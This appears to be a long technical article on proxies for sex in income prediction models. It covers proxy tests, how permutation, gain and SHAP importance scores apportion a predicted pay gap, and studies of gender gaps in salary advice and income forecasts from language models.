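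Scores averaged over everyone can also miss a small group whose sex is easy to predict. Adult has 242 people who work in private households, and 94% of them are women. Yet Sharma found that a column marking this occupation has an AUC of only 0.50 for predicting sex, because it doesn't help distinguish men from women among the other 48,600 people. A flexible model could still treat the 242 differently. An AUC for all features together can miss small groups in the same way, since it is also an average.

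The test shows only how much of a pay penalty could return. If women and men with the same features earn the same, d is zero and no penalty returns, however well the features predict sex. Measuring the actual effect requires comparing the income model's predictions for men and women.

### Two studies from 2026

In *Structural Gender Bias in Credit Scoring*, Navya, Sreekanth and Uma Sankari (2026) looked for proxies for gender in the records of 30,000 credit card customers in Taiwan. Their main models predicted whether a customer would default. The researchers used two kinds of model and three ways of balancing defaulters against other customers. They ran each combination with and without personal details such as age and marital status, for a total of twelve configurations. In each configuration, they also trained a second model to predict the customer's gender from the remaining features.

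Predictions of gender reached an AUC of 0.65. Age was the strongest predictor, followed by marital status, and predictions were better with the personal details than without them. Among the financial features, the credit limit and the latest bill carried the most information about gender. The default predictions passed the standard fairness checks in all twelve configurations, with little difference between the shares of men and women predicted to default.

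An AUC of 0.65 shows that information about gender is available to the model. This is a weaker finding than the researchers' conclusion that the models contain hidden bias that the standard checks can't detect. The AUC is well above guessing but below the 0.70 that a single column achieves in the running example, where it brings back a sixth of the penalty. When men and women still get similar predictions overall, the information about gender does little to separate them on this outcome, although it could matter much more in a model of income, where the gap between the sexes is large.

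Sharma's study proposes a test designed to catch small groups. For each feature, it finds the value or range of values in which the protected group is most concentrated, and calls the group's share there the feature's proxy capacity. A feature fails if that share reaches a threshold

T = Bπ / (1 − π + Bπ),

where π is the group's share of the whole dataset and B is the factor by which a value must raise the odds of belonging to the group. The formula demands equally strong evidence for rare and common groups. With B set at 19, the threshold for women in UCI Adult is 90.4%, and only two values exceed it: "Wife" and work in private households. "Husband" fails the corresponding test for men. Marital status passes, because being married to a civilian raises the odds of being a man only about fourfold.

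The second half of the method is meant to keep a failed feature useful. A model trained with data on the protected group calculates a correction for each person from the other features, and the developer adds it to the original value. Training rewards corrections that spread the group more evenly over the feature's range and penalises large corrections. The income model then uses the corrected feature instead of the original.

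Sharma tried this on the 2018 California data in ACSIncome, with race as the protected attribute. Education failed the test for people whose race the survey records as "some other race alone". They are 11.7% of the sample but at least 29% of those without a high-school diploma, just above the 28% threshold. Removing education lowered the AUC for predicting incomes above $50,000 from 0.896 to 0.887. A corrected version preserved between 51% and 89% of education's contribution, depending on how strongly training penalised large corrections. The group's highest concentration fell only from 29% to 24% at the 89% setting, but to 14% at the 51% setting.

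Education failed only because Sharma set B at 3 for this experiment. It would have passed easily at 19, the value used for Adult. The fall of 0.009 is also small for such an important feature, probably because occupation and the other columns contain much of the same information. Sharma acknowledges that the income model could still infer race from several features together, since the correction addresses one feature at a time. Sharma works for Upstart, an American lending company that funded the research and has applied for patents on the method.

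### A language-model agent that removes proxies

Someone who knows what the columns mean can spot likely proxies without a statistical test, and so can a language model. In *Talking Trees* (Yakushev, Shutova and colleagues, 2025), OpenAI's GPT-5 built decision trees as an agent, writing and running code to inspect the data, train a tree and edit its branches. The finished tree makes predictions without a language model.

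For UCI Adult, one version of the instructions called for a tree "as gender-neutral as possible even if it harms metrics". The agent's first tree split people first by marital status. In its log, the agent described marital status as strongly tied to gender, and it planned to drop the marital status and relationship columns. It then considered dropping occupation and weekly hours too.

The instruction clearly reduced the difference between the shares of men and women whom the tree placed above $50,000. It also reduced the difference in true positive rates, the share of actual high earners whom the tree correctly placed there. The AUC fell somewhat. The researchers also tuned conventional trees in 1,000 trials for each goal. The trees tuned for AUC alone had an AUC of 0.831, but the shares of men and women they placed above $50,000 differed by 32 percentage points. Tuning for equal shares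 reduced that difference to 10 points, and tuning for equal true positive rates nearly eliminated the difference in those rates. Both lowered the AUC by 0.09 to 0.11. The agent's gender-neutral tree had a higher AUC than the trees tuned for either kind of equality, and smaller differences between men and women than the trees tuned for AUC.

Dropping two columns can't fully explain this result. According to the log, the agent also planned to give women's records more weight in training and to raise the estimates in branches where at least 60% of people were women. Both steps use sex during training, so the result doesn't isolate the effect of deleting proxies.

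In a second experiment, on school performance, making the tree more neutral on gender made it less neutral on parental education. The instructions named gender but not parental education, though the researchers checked the results on both. They measured the difference between a group's rate of positive predictions and the overall rate, divided by the overall rate. For gender this measure fell from 0.10 to 0.07, but the worst value on either attribute rose from 0.10 to 0.20.

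### For and against deleting proxies

The best evidence for deleting the sex column comes from training data in which women's outcomes are recorded wrongly. Ceccon and colleagues relabelled high-earning women in Adult's training data as low earners, left the test data unchanged, and trained logistic regressions without the sex column. With the original labels, the true positive rate was 8 points lower for women than for men. The gap grew to 21 points when a fifth of the high-earning women were relabelled, and to 55 when all of them were.

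In the employment data, where the other features predict race poorly, relabelling all employed people from the disadvantaged group widened the corresponding difference only from 5 points to 9. Without strong proxies, a model can't confine the false labels to the group they came from, so it spreads the errors over everybody. As the researchers removed Adult's features one by one, starting with those most correlated with sex, the false labels widened the difference less and less. Pay records are seldom literally false, but anyone who believes that employers underpay women can think of the relabelled women as people who would have earned more than $50,000 at a fair wage.

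The main objection to a rule against all proxies is that it would leave little to predict with, because almost every useful feature is a proxy to some degree. Corbett-Davies and Goel (2018) point out in *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness* that nearly all commonly used features are correlated with protected attributes, and that some strongly correlated ones, such as education in hiring, are legitimate grounds for a decision. In the running example, deleting occupation as well as sex gives everyone an estimate of 2.87, or $17.64 an hour. The gap disappears, but the mean squared error rises from 0.0021 to 0.0161. A lender would then overestimate the pay of a woman in care work by $2.76 an hour, and might offer her more credit than she can repay.

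Corbett-Davies and Goel go further and defend using sex itself. Their example is COMPAS, a commercial score that predicts a defendant's risk of reoffending without using sex. In Broward County, Florida, fewer than 50% of women with a score of seven reoffended, compared with more than 60% of men with the same score. Judges who relied on the score would detain some women who posed less risk than men they released.

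The argument doesn't transfer directly to income. Leaving out sex overstates women's risk of reoffending, which harms them, but it also overstates their income, which often helps them. In the running example, a woman outside care work earns $18.17 but gets an estimate of $19.43. A court that used this estimate to set damages would award her more, and a lender would offer her more credit. The man in care work would get less of both. Whether the errors matter, and to whom, depends on how the estimate is used.

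Deletion can also backfire when a person makes the final decision. *On the Fairness of Machine-Assisted Human Decisions* (2021) analyses decision-makers who hold biased beliefs about groups and receive a machine's prediction. Excluding close proxies can increase disparities because the prediction becomes less informative about true differences between the groups. For example, a loan officer who overestimates the pay gap may rely on that belief if they can see that the applicant is a woman and the income estimate ignores her occupation. The result is theoretical and depends on the decision-maker knowing the applicant's sex.

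### Separating information from stand-ins

If developers can't delete every feature correlated with sex, they need a rule for deciding which ones only stand in for it. Sharma discusses a data-based definition from economists at the Federal Reserve, under which a feature is a proxy if it is associated with the protected attribute and predicts the outcome only through that association. Among people of the same sex, such a feature would have no relation to income. Lawyers often ask instead whether someone chose a feature in order to replace the protected attribute, but a training procedure has no such intention.

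Care work isn't a proxy by this definition, since it lowers pay by 0.20 among both women and men, yet it still restores a sixth of the women's penalty. Marital status in UCI Adult isn't a proxy either. Ceccon and colleagues report that 45% of married people in the file have incomes above $50,000, compared with 7% of the unmarried. The shares for men and women are 31% and 11%, so if marital status predicted income only through sex, the difference between married and unmarried people could be at most 20 points, but it is 38. A first name would count as a proxy if names have no connection with pay beyond the sex they suggest, but the definition excludes features that contain both information about sex and separate information about pay, and those include most of the features that matter.

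*Information Theoretic Measures for Fairness-aware Feature Selection* (2021) estimates how much each feature adds to accuracy and to discrimination, then combines the two estimates into a single score rather than a yes-or-no judgment. Someone still has to decide how much discrimination to accept for a gain in accuracy.

Developers who have no data on sex sometimes guess it from the other features and then make the predictions independent of the guess. *Geometry of Relaxed Fair Regression* (2026) proves that this doesn't guarantee independence from actual sex. In the running example, suppose half the people in each occupation work part time, 63 women and 37 men in all. Suppose also that the best guess of sex is still "woman" for every care worker and "man" for everyone else. A model that gives part-timers lower estimates, whatever their occupation, treats the two guessed groups identically.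 It still gives women lower estimates on average, because more of them work part time.

If the training data records sex, a developer can separate the two kinds of information more directly. A model trained on sex and occupation gives care work its correct coefficient of −0.20. Averaging the model's predictions over both sexes removes the 0.017 that had returned through occupation and leaves a gap of 0.08. Whether the developer should also remove the 0.08 depends on why more women than men do care work, which no test for proxies can determine.

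## What feature importance shows about dependence on sex

Feature-importance methods give each input a score meant to show how much a model depends on it. The common methods measure different things, and none of the usual rankings measures the gap between the predictions for men and women. Auditors can therefore be wrong when they take a low rank for sex as a sign that it hardly matters to the predictions, as they often do.

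The running example is small enough to work out by hand. The model trained on both sex and occupation subtracts 0.10 for women and 0.20 for care workers, and it makes no errors.

### Shuffled columns and tree splits

Permutation importance measures how much a model's error grows when an analyst shuffles one feature's values among the people in the data:

importance of feature j = error with column j shuffled − error with the original data.

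The model stays the same. In the example, shuffling sex gives half the people the wrong sex on average and changes their estimates by 0.10, so the mean squared error rises by 0.5 × 0.10² = 0.005. Shuffling care work gives 48% of people the wrong occupation and changes their estimates by 0.20, so the error rises by 0.48 × 0.20² = 0.0192.

These figures show how much this particular model's accuracy relies on each column. To find out whether a column is needed at all, a developer can delete it and retrain the model. The error then rises by only 0.0021 without sex and 0.0080 without care work, because each column partly makes up for the loss of the other. *All Models are Wrong, but Many are Useful* (2018) distinguishes these two measures, since comparing two models doesn't measure how much either one relies on a feature.

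Shuffling sex also creates unrealistic records. In UCI Adult, it would record about a third of the husbands as women. The training data contain practically no such people, so a flexible model's estimates for them are close to arbitrary, yet those estimates affect the measured importance of sex. *Unrestricted Permutation forces Extrapolation* (2019) warns against using permutation methods with flexible models when features are correlated.

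Software for decision trees often reports gain instead, which is the total reduction in training error from all the splits on a feature. For squared error, a split of n people into groups of n₁ and n₂ with average outcomes ȳ₁ and ȳ₂ has a gain of

(n₁ × n₂ / n) × (ȳ₁ − ȳ₂)².

Gain describes how training built the tree, and it can depend heavily on the order of the splits. A tree fitted to the running example splits on care work first, because that split has the larger gain, and then on sex within each occupation. Care work gets 87% of the total gain. A tree that split on sex first would make the same predictions, but sex would get just over half of the gain.

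### SHAP values

SHAP values take their rule from game theory. In 1953 Lloyd Shapley proposed dividing a team's earnings by what each member adds on joining, averaged over every order in which the team could assemble. With features as the members and one person's prediction as the earnings, feature i gets

φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ].

Here n is the number of features, and the sum covers every set S of the other features. The term v(S) is the average prediction when the features in S have this person's values and the remaining features have values taken from randomly chosen people.

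For a woman in care work, the calculation starts from the average prediction of 2.87. Adding her sex lowers it to 2.82, and then adding her occupation lowers it to 2.70. If her occupation is added first, the prediction falls to 2.75, and adding her sex then lowers it to 2.70. Both orders give −0.05 for sex and −0.12 for care work, which add up to the difference between her prediction and the average.

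A SHAP value therefore explains one prediction. To rank features for a whole dataset, analysts usually average the absolute SHAP values. *Census income classification with XGBoost*, the SHAP software's own example with UCI Adult, shows these averages in a bar chart. In the running example, the averages are 0.05 for sex and 0.096 for care work.

| | Sex | Care work |
|---|---|---|
| Rise in squared error after shuffling | 0.0050 | 0.0192 |
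| Rise in squared error after deleting and retraining | 0.0021 | 0.0080 |
| Gain per person, care work split first | 0.0021 | 0.0140 |
| Gain per person, sex split first | 0.0081 | 0.0080 |
| Mean absolute SHAP value | 0.050 | 0.096 |
| Part of the predicted gap | 0.10 | 0.08 |

Occupation ranks first by permutation importance, SHAP and gain in the tree that training would produce, but sex accounts for more of the gap in predicted pay between men and women. Occupation ranks higher because these measures count every difference in predicted pay, including differences between people of the same sex, and whether someone does care work distinguishes people within each sex as well as men from women.

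### Splitting the predicted gap by feature

Anyone who wants to know where a predicted gap comes from should keep the signs of the SHAP values and average them separately for men and women. Care work averages +0.04 among men and −0.04 among women, a difference of 0.08. Sex averages +0.05 and −0.05, a difference of 0.10. The differences add up to the predicted gap of 0.18, and they do so for any model:

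Σᵢ (men's average φᵢ − women's average φᵢ) = men's average prediction − women's average prediction.

This holds because each person's SHAP values add up to their prediction minus an overall average, which is the same for everyone and so cancels out when one group's mean is subtracted from the other's. SHAP's *Explaining quantitative measures of fairness* recommends this split and provides a function that plots it. The split is better to report than a ranking because it is in the same units as the gap and shows which features widen it and which narrow it.

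In this example the split matches the Oaxaca-Blinder decomposition, with 0.08 explained and 0.10 unexplained. The match is less exact when features interact. In the earlier variant, where care work costs women 0.30 and men 0.20, the unexplained part was 0.16 at men's rates and 0.12 at women's. SHAP gives sex the average, 0.14, which hides the choice of rates that Oaxaca-Blinder leaves to the analyst.

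For models that predict whether income exceeds a cut-off such as $50,000, software often gives SHAP values in log-odds, the logarithm of the odds of exceeding it. Those values can show how much each feature contributes to the gap between men's and women's average log-odds, but not how much it contributes to the gap between the shares of men and women whom the model places above $50,000.

A different calculation is more useful for deciding whether to delete a feature. In *Fair Feature Importance Scores via Feature Occlusion and Permutation*, Little, Navarro and colleagues (2026) score each feature by how much a measure of unfairness changes when the model is retrained without it. In the running example, retraining without care work leaves the gap at 0.18, so care work would score zero, even though the original model lowers women's average estimate through it. This score is consistent with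 the SHAP split, which describes only the original model and not the one that would replace it.

### Models without a sex column

An unaware model has no sex column to shuffle, so the importance of sex is always zero. In the version trained on occupation alone, the credit moves to care work. Its permutation importance rises from 0.0192 to 0.028, and SHAP attributes the whole predicted gap of 0.097 to it. The explanation doesn't separate the 0.08 due to occupation from the 0.017 due to the women's penalty.

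*Biased Models Have Biased Explanations* (2020) treats a negligible SHAP value for the protected attribute as equivalent to demographic parity, in which predictions have the same distribution in each group. The unaware model is a counterexample, and there are others in real data. In *Explainability for fair machine learning*, Begley, Schwedes and colleagues (2020) trained a model on UCI Adult and retrained it with a penalty for depending on sex. The credit for sex fell to zero and shifted to marital status and relationship. But the two models predicted the same outcome for more than 98% of people in the test data, and the difference between the shares of men and women predicted to earn over $50,000 only fell from 0.193 to 0.184.

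The total didn't change much because shifting attribution from one feature to another doesn't affect it. If the SHAP values for sex shrink while the predictions stay the same, those for other features must grow. An auditor who looks at the total gap first will see the problem whichever feature it is attributed to.

Putting sex back into a model as a diagnostic can help locate the source of a gap. SHAP's documentation demonstrates this on simulated loans. The simulation under-reports women's job history and, in the training data, their defaults. These errors push women's predicted risk in opposite directions, so the average predictions for men and women look equal, but breaking the difference down by feature shows both effects. Without sex as an input, SHAP attributes the effect of the misreported defaults to a shopping score that is correlated with sex. When sex is added, SHAP attributes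 that effect to sex instead, while the effect attributed to job history stays the same.

In the running example, the same step moves the 0.017 from care work back to sex. The programmer of the simulation knows that men and women are equally likely to default, but an employer who sees importance move to sex learns only that pay differs between men and women within the recorded categories.

### Two kinds of SHAP

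The SHAP values so far are interventional, which means that random people supply the missing features, whatever is already known about the person. Conditional SHAP draws the missing features only from people who share the known values:

v(S) = E[ f(X) | X_S = x_S ].

For the woman in care work, adding her sex first now lowers the expected prediction from 2.87 to 2.78, compared with 2.82 before. The extra 0.04 arises because women are more likely than average to do care work. Part of occupation's effect is therefore attributed to sex, and the predicted gap of 0.18 splits into 0.132 for sex and 0.048 for care work.

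Conditional SHAP can even credit sex in a model that doesn't use it, if the analyst includes sex among the features to explain. Knowing that someone is a woman changes what the unaware model can be expected to predict, since it changes the odds that she does care work. The split of the 0.097 gap depends entirely on the method:

| Unaware model | Sex | Care work |
|---|---|---|
| Interventional SHAP | 0 | 0.097 |
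| Conditional SHAP | 0.048 | 0.048 |

Frye, de Mijolla and colleagues (2020), in *Shapley explainability on the data manifold*, compared interventional and conditional SHAP on UCI Adult, using two neural networks that made the same prediction for 98.5% of people. The first used sex without restriction, and the second was trained not to use it. Interventional SHAP assigned sex some importance in the first network and none in the second, while conditional SHAP gave similar explanations for both. Frye and colleagues count this in favour of conditional SHAP, arguing that two models that behave alike on real people have the same gender bias.

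Others draw the opposite conclusion from the same property. *Manifold Restricted Interventional Shapley Values* (2023) describes a model that outputs the value of one feature and ignores another. Conditional SHAP credits both features because they are correlated, which the paper calls misleading. According to *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026), Janzing and colleagues recommend interventional SHAP for almost all purposes, while Aas and colleagues prefer conditional SHAP for managing financial risk because interventional SHAP tests the model on combinations of features that never occur.

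*True to the Model or True to the Data?* (2020) argues that the choice between interventional and conditional SHAP should depend on the use, and for sex in an income model that seems right. Interventional SHAP is suited to showing whether the sex entry itself changes the estimates. Conditional SHAP shows how far the estimates vary with sex, whether directly or through related features, but an auditor who has data on sex can measure this more easily by comparing average predictions for each sex. *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (2020) points out that conditional SHAP also requires the analyst to build a second model of how the features are related, and that errors in that model become errors in the explanation.

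Allowing impossible combinations of feature values also affects stricter forms of explanation. *Fairness of Classifiers in the Presence of Constraints between Features* (2026) studies explanations that list a smallest set of feature values sufficient to guarantee a decision. In one example, the only such set contains no protected attribute when the analysis allows every combination of values, but the protected attribute is sufficient by itself once the analysis excludes combinations that can't occur.

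### Published rankings for UCI Adult

Sex usually ranks well below marital status and relationship. *Measuring Implicit Bias Using SHAP Feature Importance and Fuzzy Cognitive Maps* (Grau, Nápoles and colleagues, 2023) trains a random forest on all 14 attributes and reports the mean absolute SHAP value of each. It also measures each feature's association with sex on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Feature | Rank | Mean absolute SHAP value | Association with sex |
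|---|---|---|---|
| Marital status | 1 | 0.066 | 0.46 |
| Relationship | 2 | 0.055 | 0.65 |
| Capital gains | 3 | 0.046 | 0.03 |
| Occupation | 4 | 0.040 | 0.42 |
| Age | 5 | 0.039 | 0.07 |
| Education, as a number | 6 | 0.037 | 0.09 |
| Sex | 9 | 0.014 | 1 |

The two top-ranked features are also the two most closely associated with sex. They can supply much of the information that sex would add, so its rank of ninth is little guide to how much the forest's predictions for men and women differ. The ranking also splits the importance of education between two columns that record the same fact. The other education column has a value of 0.026, and together the two could reach 0.063, nearly as much as marital status.

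Grau and colleagues then tried to measure the hidden influence of sex by spreading each person's SHAP values through a network that links associated features. For one person with a low income, sex rose from one of the least relevant features to the second most relevant. This is weaker evidence that the forest depends on sex than it looks, because the links come from associations between the columns and not from the forest's predictions. Sex gains influence in the network mainly because it can be inferred from other columns.

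Feature importance rankings differ between models and between methods of estimating the same quantity. In *FairLint-DL*, Rathod and Tizpaz-Niari (2026) trained a neural network on Adult and found that education was the most important feature, followed by age and marital status, which were almost tied. *Energy-Based Model for Accurate Estimation of Shapley Values in Feature Attribution* (2024) compared several estimation methods on one network. Its own method gave little importance to sex, marital status and relationship, while another gave prominence to relationship and sex, and a third to marital status and relationship. An auditor could therefore report sex as important or unimportant for the same model, depending on the estimation method.

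Little and colleagues found a different ranking when they scored features by their effect on fairness instead of accuracy. Being a husband was the most harmful feature for equality between men and women, while capital gains were among the most useful for accuracy. Weekly hours mattered for both, so removing them would narrow the gap but reduce accuracy.

### Recent tests of explanations as fairness checks

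Rathod and Tizpaz-Niari found that race had almost no importance in a model whose predictions differed greatly by race. Race had a mean SHAP value of only 0.010, against 0.891 for education, yet one racial group's rate of high-income predictions was 56% of the other's. They suggest that race acts through correlated features. That is plausible, but Black people in Adult are only half as likely as people overall to have incomes above the cut-off, so an accurate model would produce a large difference in any case.

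Their tool also labels 96% of the people it tested as victims of discrimination, but the score behind that label doesn't measure dependence on protected attributes. The tool varies a person's age, race, sex and native country, averages the predicted probabilities, and measures how uncertain the average is. Someone whose predicted chance of a high income stayed at 30% through all these changes would score 0.88, and anything above 0.1 counts as discriminatory. The tool's second measure, a person's lowest predicted probability divided by their highest, does capture dependence. It averaged 0.58, but it covers all four attributes together and doesn't isolate sex.

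Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026) proved a more general limit in *The Attribution Impossibility*. When features are correlated, no importance ranking can at once be faithful to the individual model, remain stable when the model is retrained, and rank every pair of features. In gradient boosting, the feature that the first tree splits on first absorbs the signal it shares with the others, so later trees gain less from those other features. In the paper's basic model, if two equally informative features have correlation ρ, the one used first gets 1/(1 − ρ²) times as much credit as the other. At a correlation of 0.8, it gets 2.8 times as much, and which feature is used first is random.

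Caraker and colleagues found that SHAP feature rankings were unstable in 68% of the 77 public datasets they surveyed. They conclude that SHAP audits for proxy discrimination are unreliable when features are correlated, since a new random seed can change which feature appears responsible. This instability mainly affects features that are close to interchangeable, such as Adult's two education columns, and is less of a problem for pairs with clearly different effects. It changes how credit is divided among features, not the size of the predicted gap. Caraker and colleagues recommend averaging SHAP values over at least 25 retrained models and reporting a tie when two features can't be told apart. For marital status and relationship, an auditor could also report their combined contribution.

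The answer also depends on which gap between men and women the auditor divides among the features. In *Shapley meets Rawls*, Amri-Jouidel, Kemel and Mussard (2026) trained a classifier on four columns of Adult, excluding sex. The share of actual high earners it correctly identified was about 24 percentage points higher for men than for women. Under Shapley's rule, age contributed 21.5 points to this gap, weekly hours 14.1 and education 3.4, though education's contribution was too small to distinguish from zero. Marital status reduced the gap by 14.8 points. In Begley and colleagues' model, by contrast, marital status was a major source of the gap in the overall shares of men and women predicted to be high earners. Removing marital status to narrow that gap could therefore widen the gap in correctly identified high earners.

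Amri-Jouidel and colleagues also tried four other rules for dividing the credit. Age accounted for 54% to 170% of the gap, depending on the rule (a share can exceed 100% when other features offset it). Age and weekly hours widened the gap under all five rules, so the direction of these effects is much more certain than their size.

Equal average SHAP values for men and women would not show that a model's predictions are independent of sex, because averages can hide differences in spread. *Model Monitoring in the Absence of Labeled Data via Feature Attributions Distributions* (2025) proves that if the whole distribution of SHAP values is the same in both groups, the distribution of predictions is too. But predictions can have the same distribution even when SHAP values do not, because differences in separate features can cancel out. Hwang, Bell and colleagues (2025) also showed, in *SHAP-based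 Explanations are Sensitive to Feature Representation*, that explanations can be manipulated to make a protected attribute look less important than it is.

### Causes and discrimination

A non-zero interventional SHAP value for sex firmly establishes only that the model's estimates change when the entry for sex changes. An auditor with access to the model can confirm this without SHAP by changing the entry and running the model again. *Counterfactual, Per-Decision Bias Auditing for Automated Hiring* (2026) favours this kind of test for proxies for protected attributes, after finding that attribution size did not identify the decisions that had been changed.

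The statement is about the model and doesn't extend to the employer. The three firms with identical payroll files but different causes of the gap would also get identical SHAP values. The word "interventional" can mislead here because the intervention changes an entry in the model's input and nothing in the labour market. SHAP's documentation makes a similar point about its loan example. If reported income lowers women's scores, the explanation looks the same whether women earn less or the data under-report their earnings.

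Credit given to occupation is just as ambiguous. *On Explaining Unfairness* (2024) notes that dividing a disparity among features ignores possible causal relationships between them. Sex affects income partly through occupation, so part of the 0.08 credited to care work may also be an effect of sex, which a SHAP split does not show separately.

Sonna and Grastien (2025), in *On Explaining Proxy Discrimination and Unfairness in Individual Decisions*, try to build the missing judgment into the explanation. They identify unjustified proxies by comparing people of equal "aptitude", a property relevant to the task and independent of group membership. Someone has to decide what aptitude is and which men and women have the same amount of it, and disputes about pay are mostly about those questions. An auditor can say that the model predicts lower incomes for women partly because more of them do care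 work, but would need hiring records, job evaluations or other evidence from outside the model to say whether that part of the gap is discriminatory.

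## Language models that estimate or advise on pay

A language model writes text by repeatedly predicting what is likely to come next, and anyone can ask it about pay even if nobody trained it to estimate incomes. Users describe a person in ordinary sentences, which can also reveal the person's sex, so there is no sex column to delete or shuffle. Users may say that they are women, paste in a CV with a first name at the top, or write "she" about a candidate. A career break to look after children also suggests a woman, as a proxy does in a table of data.

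Some chatbots keep information from earlier conversations, so the request may not need to contain any of these cues. Sorokovikova, Chizhov and colleagues (2025) point out in *Surface Fairness, Deep Bias* that such a chatbot has probably already collected the user's personal details. A user who asks it for salary advice therefore has no obvious way to leave out their sex.

Researchers test whether a language model's answers depend on sex in much the same way as they would test a model with a sex column. They send the same request many times, changing only the cue to the person's sex, and compare the average answers. Some requests are for forecasts, such as what a person with a given record earns, and these can be judged by their accuracy about the labour market. Most are for advice, such as what salary a candidate should request, which can change what the candidate goes on to earn.

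### Salary advice from models released in 2026

Born, Curhan and Bowles (2026), in *AI Advice Reinforces Traditional Gender Roles*, sent 20,000 requests to each of four models: GPT-5.4-mini and Claude Sonnet 4.6, both released in 2026, and the older Gemini 2.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 70B. The candidates had the same qualifications and experience and differed only in their first names and matching pronouns.

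All four models recommended a higher target salary for men. The gap was smallest for Llama 3.3 70B, at $1,594, and largest for Claude Sonnet 4.6, at $15,915. The average gap was $5,820, but that figure depends on how much weight each model gets, so Born and colleagues emphasize the gap's direction more than its average size. The models also suggested a wider negotiating range for men. Claude Sonnet 4.6's range was $60,596 wide for men and $53,704 for women.

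A smaller experiment used 6,000 open-ended requests that stated the candidate's gender outright. The candidates were 35 or 45 years old and worked as marketing managers, IT managers or management consultants. Men got higher pay recommendations in all six combinations of age and job, by $2,408 on average. This result helps answer one objection to the larger experiment, that first names can also suggest age, race or social class.

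The four models also ranked 25 terms that a candidate could negotiate. The odds of a higher ranking were about 2.3 times as high for women as for men for remote or hybrid work and for parental leave, but 39% lower for women for stock options. The requests did not mention children or family. Born and colleagues had 500 American adults rate how closely each term fits a traditional breadwinner or caregiver, and the models tended to rank the terms that fit a caregiver higher for women.

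Such rankings could affect pay too. Stock options are part of pay, and a woman who negotiates shorter hours earns less in a year at the same hourly rate. But the experiments didn't test whether people follow the advice. Companies also update their models often, so the figures may not hold for versions later than the ones Born and colleagues tested.

### Earlier experiments

*Asking an AI for salary negotiation advice is a matter of concern* (Geiger, O'Sullivan and colleagues, 2024) tested four versions of ChatGPT in June 2024. Each request asked for an opening salary offer for a recent graduate whom Google was hiring as a programme manager. The researchers varied the graduate's pronouns, university and field of study, and wrote each request from both the graduate's side and the employer's. They repeated every combination 13 times, for a total of 98,800 requests per version.

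All four versions recommended about $1,000 more, or 1% of the salary, for "he" than for "she" when the graduate asked, but none showed a statistically significant difference when the employer asked. GPT-4o recommended $809 less to a graduate with "she" pronouns than to one with "he" pronouns, and $1,452 less to one who gave no pronouns.

Field of study affected the recommendation far more than pronouns did. Naming computer science raised it by $5,991 on average compared with naming no field, while nursing lowered it by $5,980 and education by $9,197. Most graduates in nursing and education are women, so a model unaffected by pronouns could still recommend less to women on average. Job titles can also have a larger effect than the pronouns did. In *Pro-AI Bias in Large Language Models* (2026), 11 models gave salary estimates about 10% higher when an otherwise identical job had an AI-related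 title.

*Quantifying Gender Bias in Large Language Models* (Gerszberg, Hamori and Lo, 2026) tested models from 2023 and 2024 in the role of a hiring manager, using 120 real résumés and changing only the names or pronouns. Across all models, women were 14% more likely to be hired than men with the same résumé, and most models also rated them as better qualified. Yet every model except GPT-4 and Gemini offered women less pay on average. The gap was under 3 cents on the dollar across all industries, and the largest gap was 11 cents, in Mistral's offers for consulting. The researchers asked about hiring and pay in separate requests, so the lower offers can't be a trade-off for the higher chance of a job.

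Sorokovikova and colleagues had users describe themselves in a few words and ask what salary to request for a job in Denver. The jobs covered five fields at junior and senior level, and each model answered every request 30 times. Of 400 comparisons between personas across four models, 111 showed a significant difference. Only 40 of the 400 compared a man with a woman; the others compared ethnic groups or types of migrant.

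The researchers then combined the descriptions that had received the highest and lowest pay advice. The models recommended significantly higher pay for a "male Asian expatriate" than for a "female Hispanic refugee" in 35 of 40 tests, though this can't show how much of the difference is due to sex. A general test of ability can miss such differences in pay advice. When the models answered knowledge questions while playing different people, only 5 of 720 comparisons were significant, even before correction for the number of tests.

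Some experiments have found little difference by sex. *You Gotta be a Doctor, Lin* (2024) varied first names and found almost identical median salary recommendations for men and women. Gaps in the average recommendations were smaller than those in US earnings data, although White men's names always ranked first or second.

Sex can also affect pay through the job a model recommends. *Who Gets the Callback?* (2025) tested several open models on 332,044 real job adverts from an Indian government portal. Most models favoured men, especially for better-paid jobs, and even the most balanced model chose women 41% of the time. In the running example, this bias would add to the 0.08 gap due to occupation, while a lower salary recommendation for the same job would add to the 0.10 gap.

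### Income forecasts from census records

Language models can also do the same task as an ordinary income model. Cruz, Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2024), in *Evaluating language models as risk scores*, introduced folktexts, a software package that turns each row of ACSIncome into short sentences such as "Age is: 50 years old" and adds a two-choice question about whether the person's income is above $50,000. The model's probabilities for the two answers give its estimate of the chance of a high income.

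Cruz and colleagues tested 17 models, without training them for the task, on 160,000 people. Most of the larger models ranked people by income better than a logistic regression trained on 1.5 million records. The best had AUCs of 0.86, against 0.79 for the regression and 0.90 for gradient boosting.

The probabilities themselves were much less reliable. Those from GPT-4o mini differed from the actual shares of high earners by 24 percentage points on average. When the researchers asked the model to state a probability as a number, the error fell to 5 points. A model can rank people well and still be badly calibrated, which means its probabilities don't match how often people have high incomes.

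The researchers checked calibration by race but not by sex. Versions of Mixtral 8x22B and Yi 34B had the largest gaps, giving Black people scores 0.17 and 0.13 lower than Asian people with the same actual chance of a high income. Other models showed smaller differences, and some showed the reverse.

Shuffling the sex entries hardly changed how well the largest models ranked people. Cruz and colleagues take this as a sign that the models don't explicitly use sex. But the scores were miscalibrated by race even though race had the lowest average importance of any feature. The Llama 3 models also relied heavily on occupation, a common proxy for sex.

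Researchers still use language models to estimate incomes. In July 2026, *Inferential Evaluation of Surrogate-Derived Models under Covariate Shift* (2026) used Gemini 3.5 Flash to estimate annual incomes for about 1,200 people in census data, as stand-ins for their recorded incomes. An income model trained on estimates like these will learn the language model's pay gap, which may be larger or smaller than the real one.

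### When a forecast becomes advice

One defence of lower figures for women is that women do earn less, even in the same occupation, and an accurate model should predict this. The experiments on advice don't fit that explanation well. Born and colleagues' four models assessed the same candidates, but the largest gap was ten times the smallest, so they can't all be accurate forecasts of the same market. In Geiger and colleagues' experiment, the gap disappeared when the employer asked, although the job and the labour market were the same. (The wording may be part of the reason, since the graduates declared their pronouns and the employers used them in passing.)

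Language models don't always reproduce the pay gap between men and women when they describe workers. *Generating the Modal Worker* (2025) used four models to generate fictional workers in 41 occupations. In the 25 occupations where official figures allowed a comparison by sex, men typically earned $7,592 more than women. Three of the models typically gave men and women the same salary, and Gemini's typical gap was $750. These salaries are too equal to be accurate forecasts, but they would do less harm as advice.

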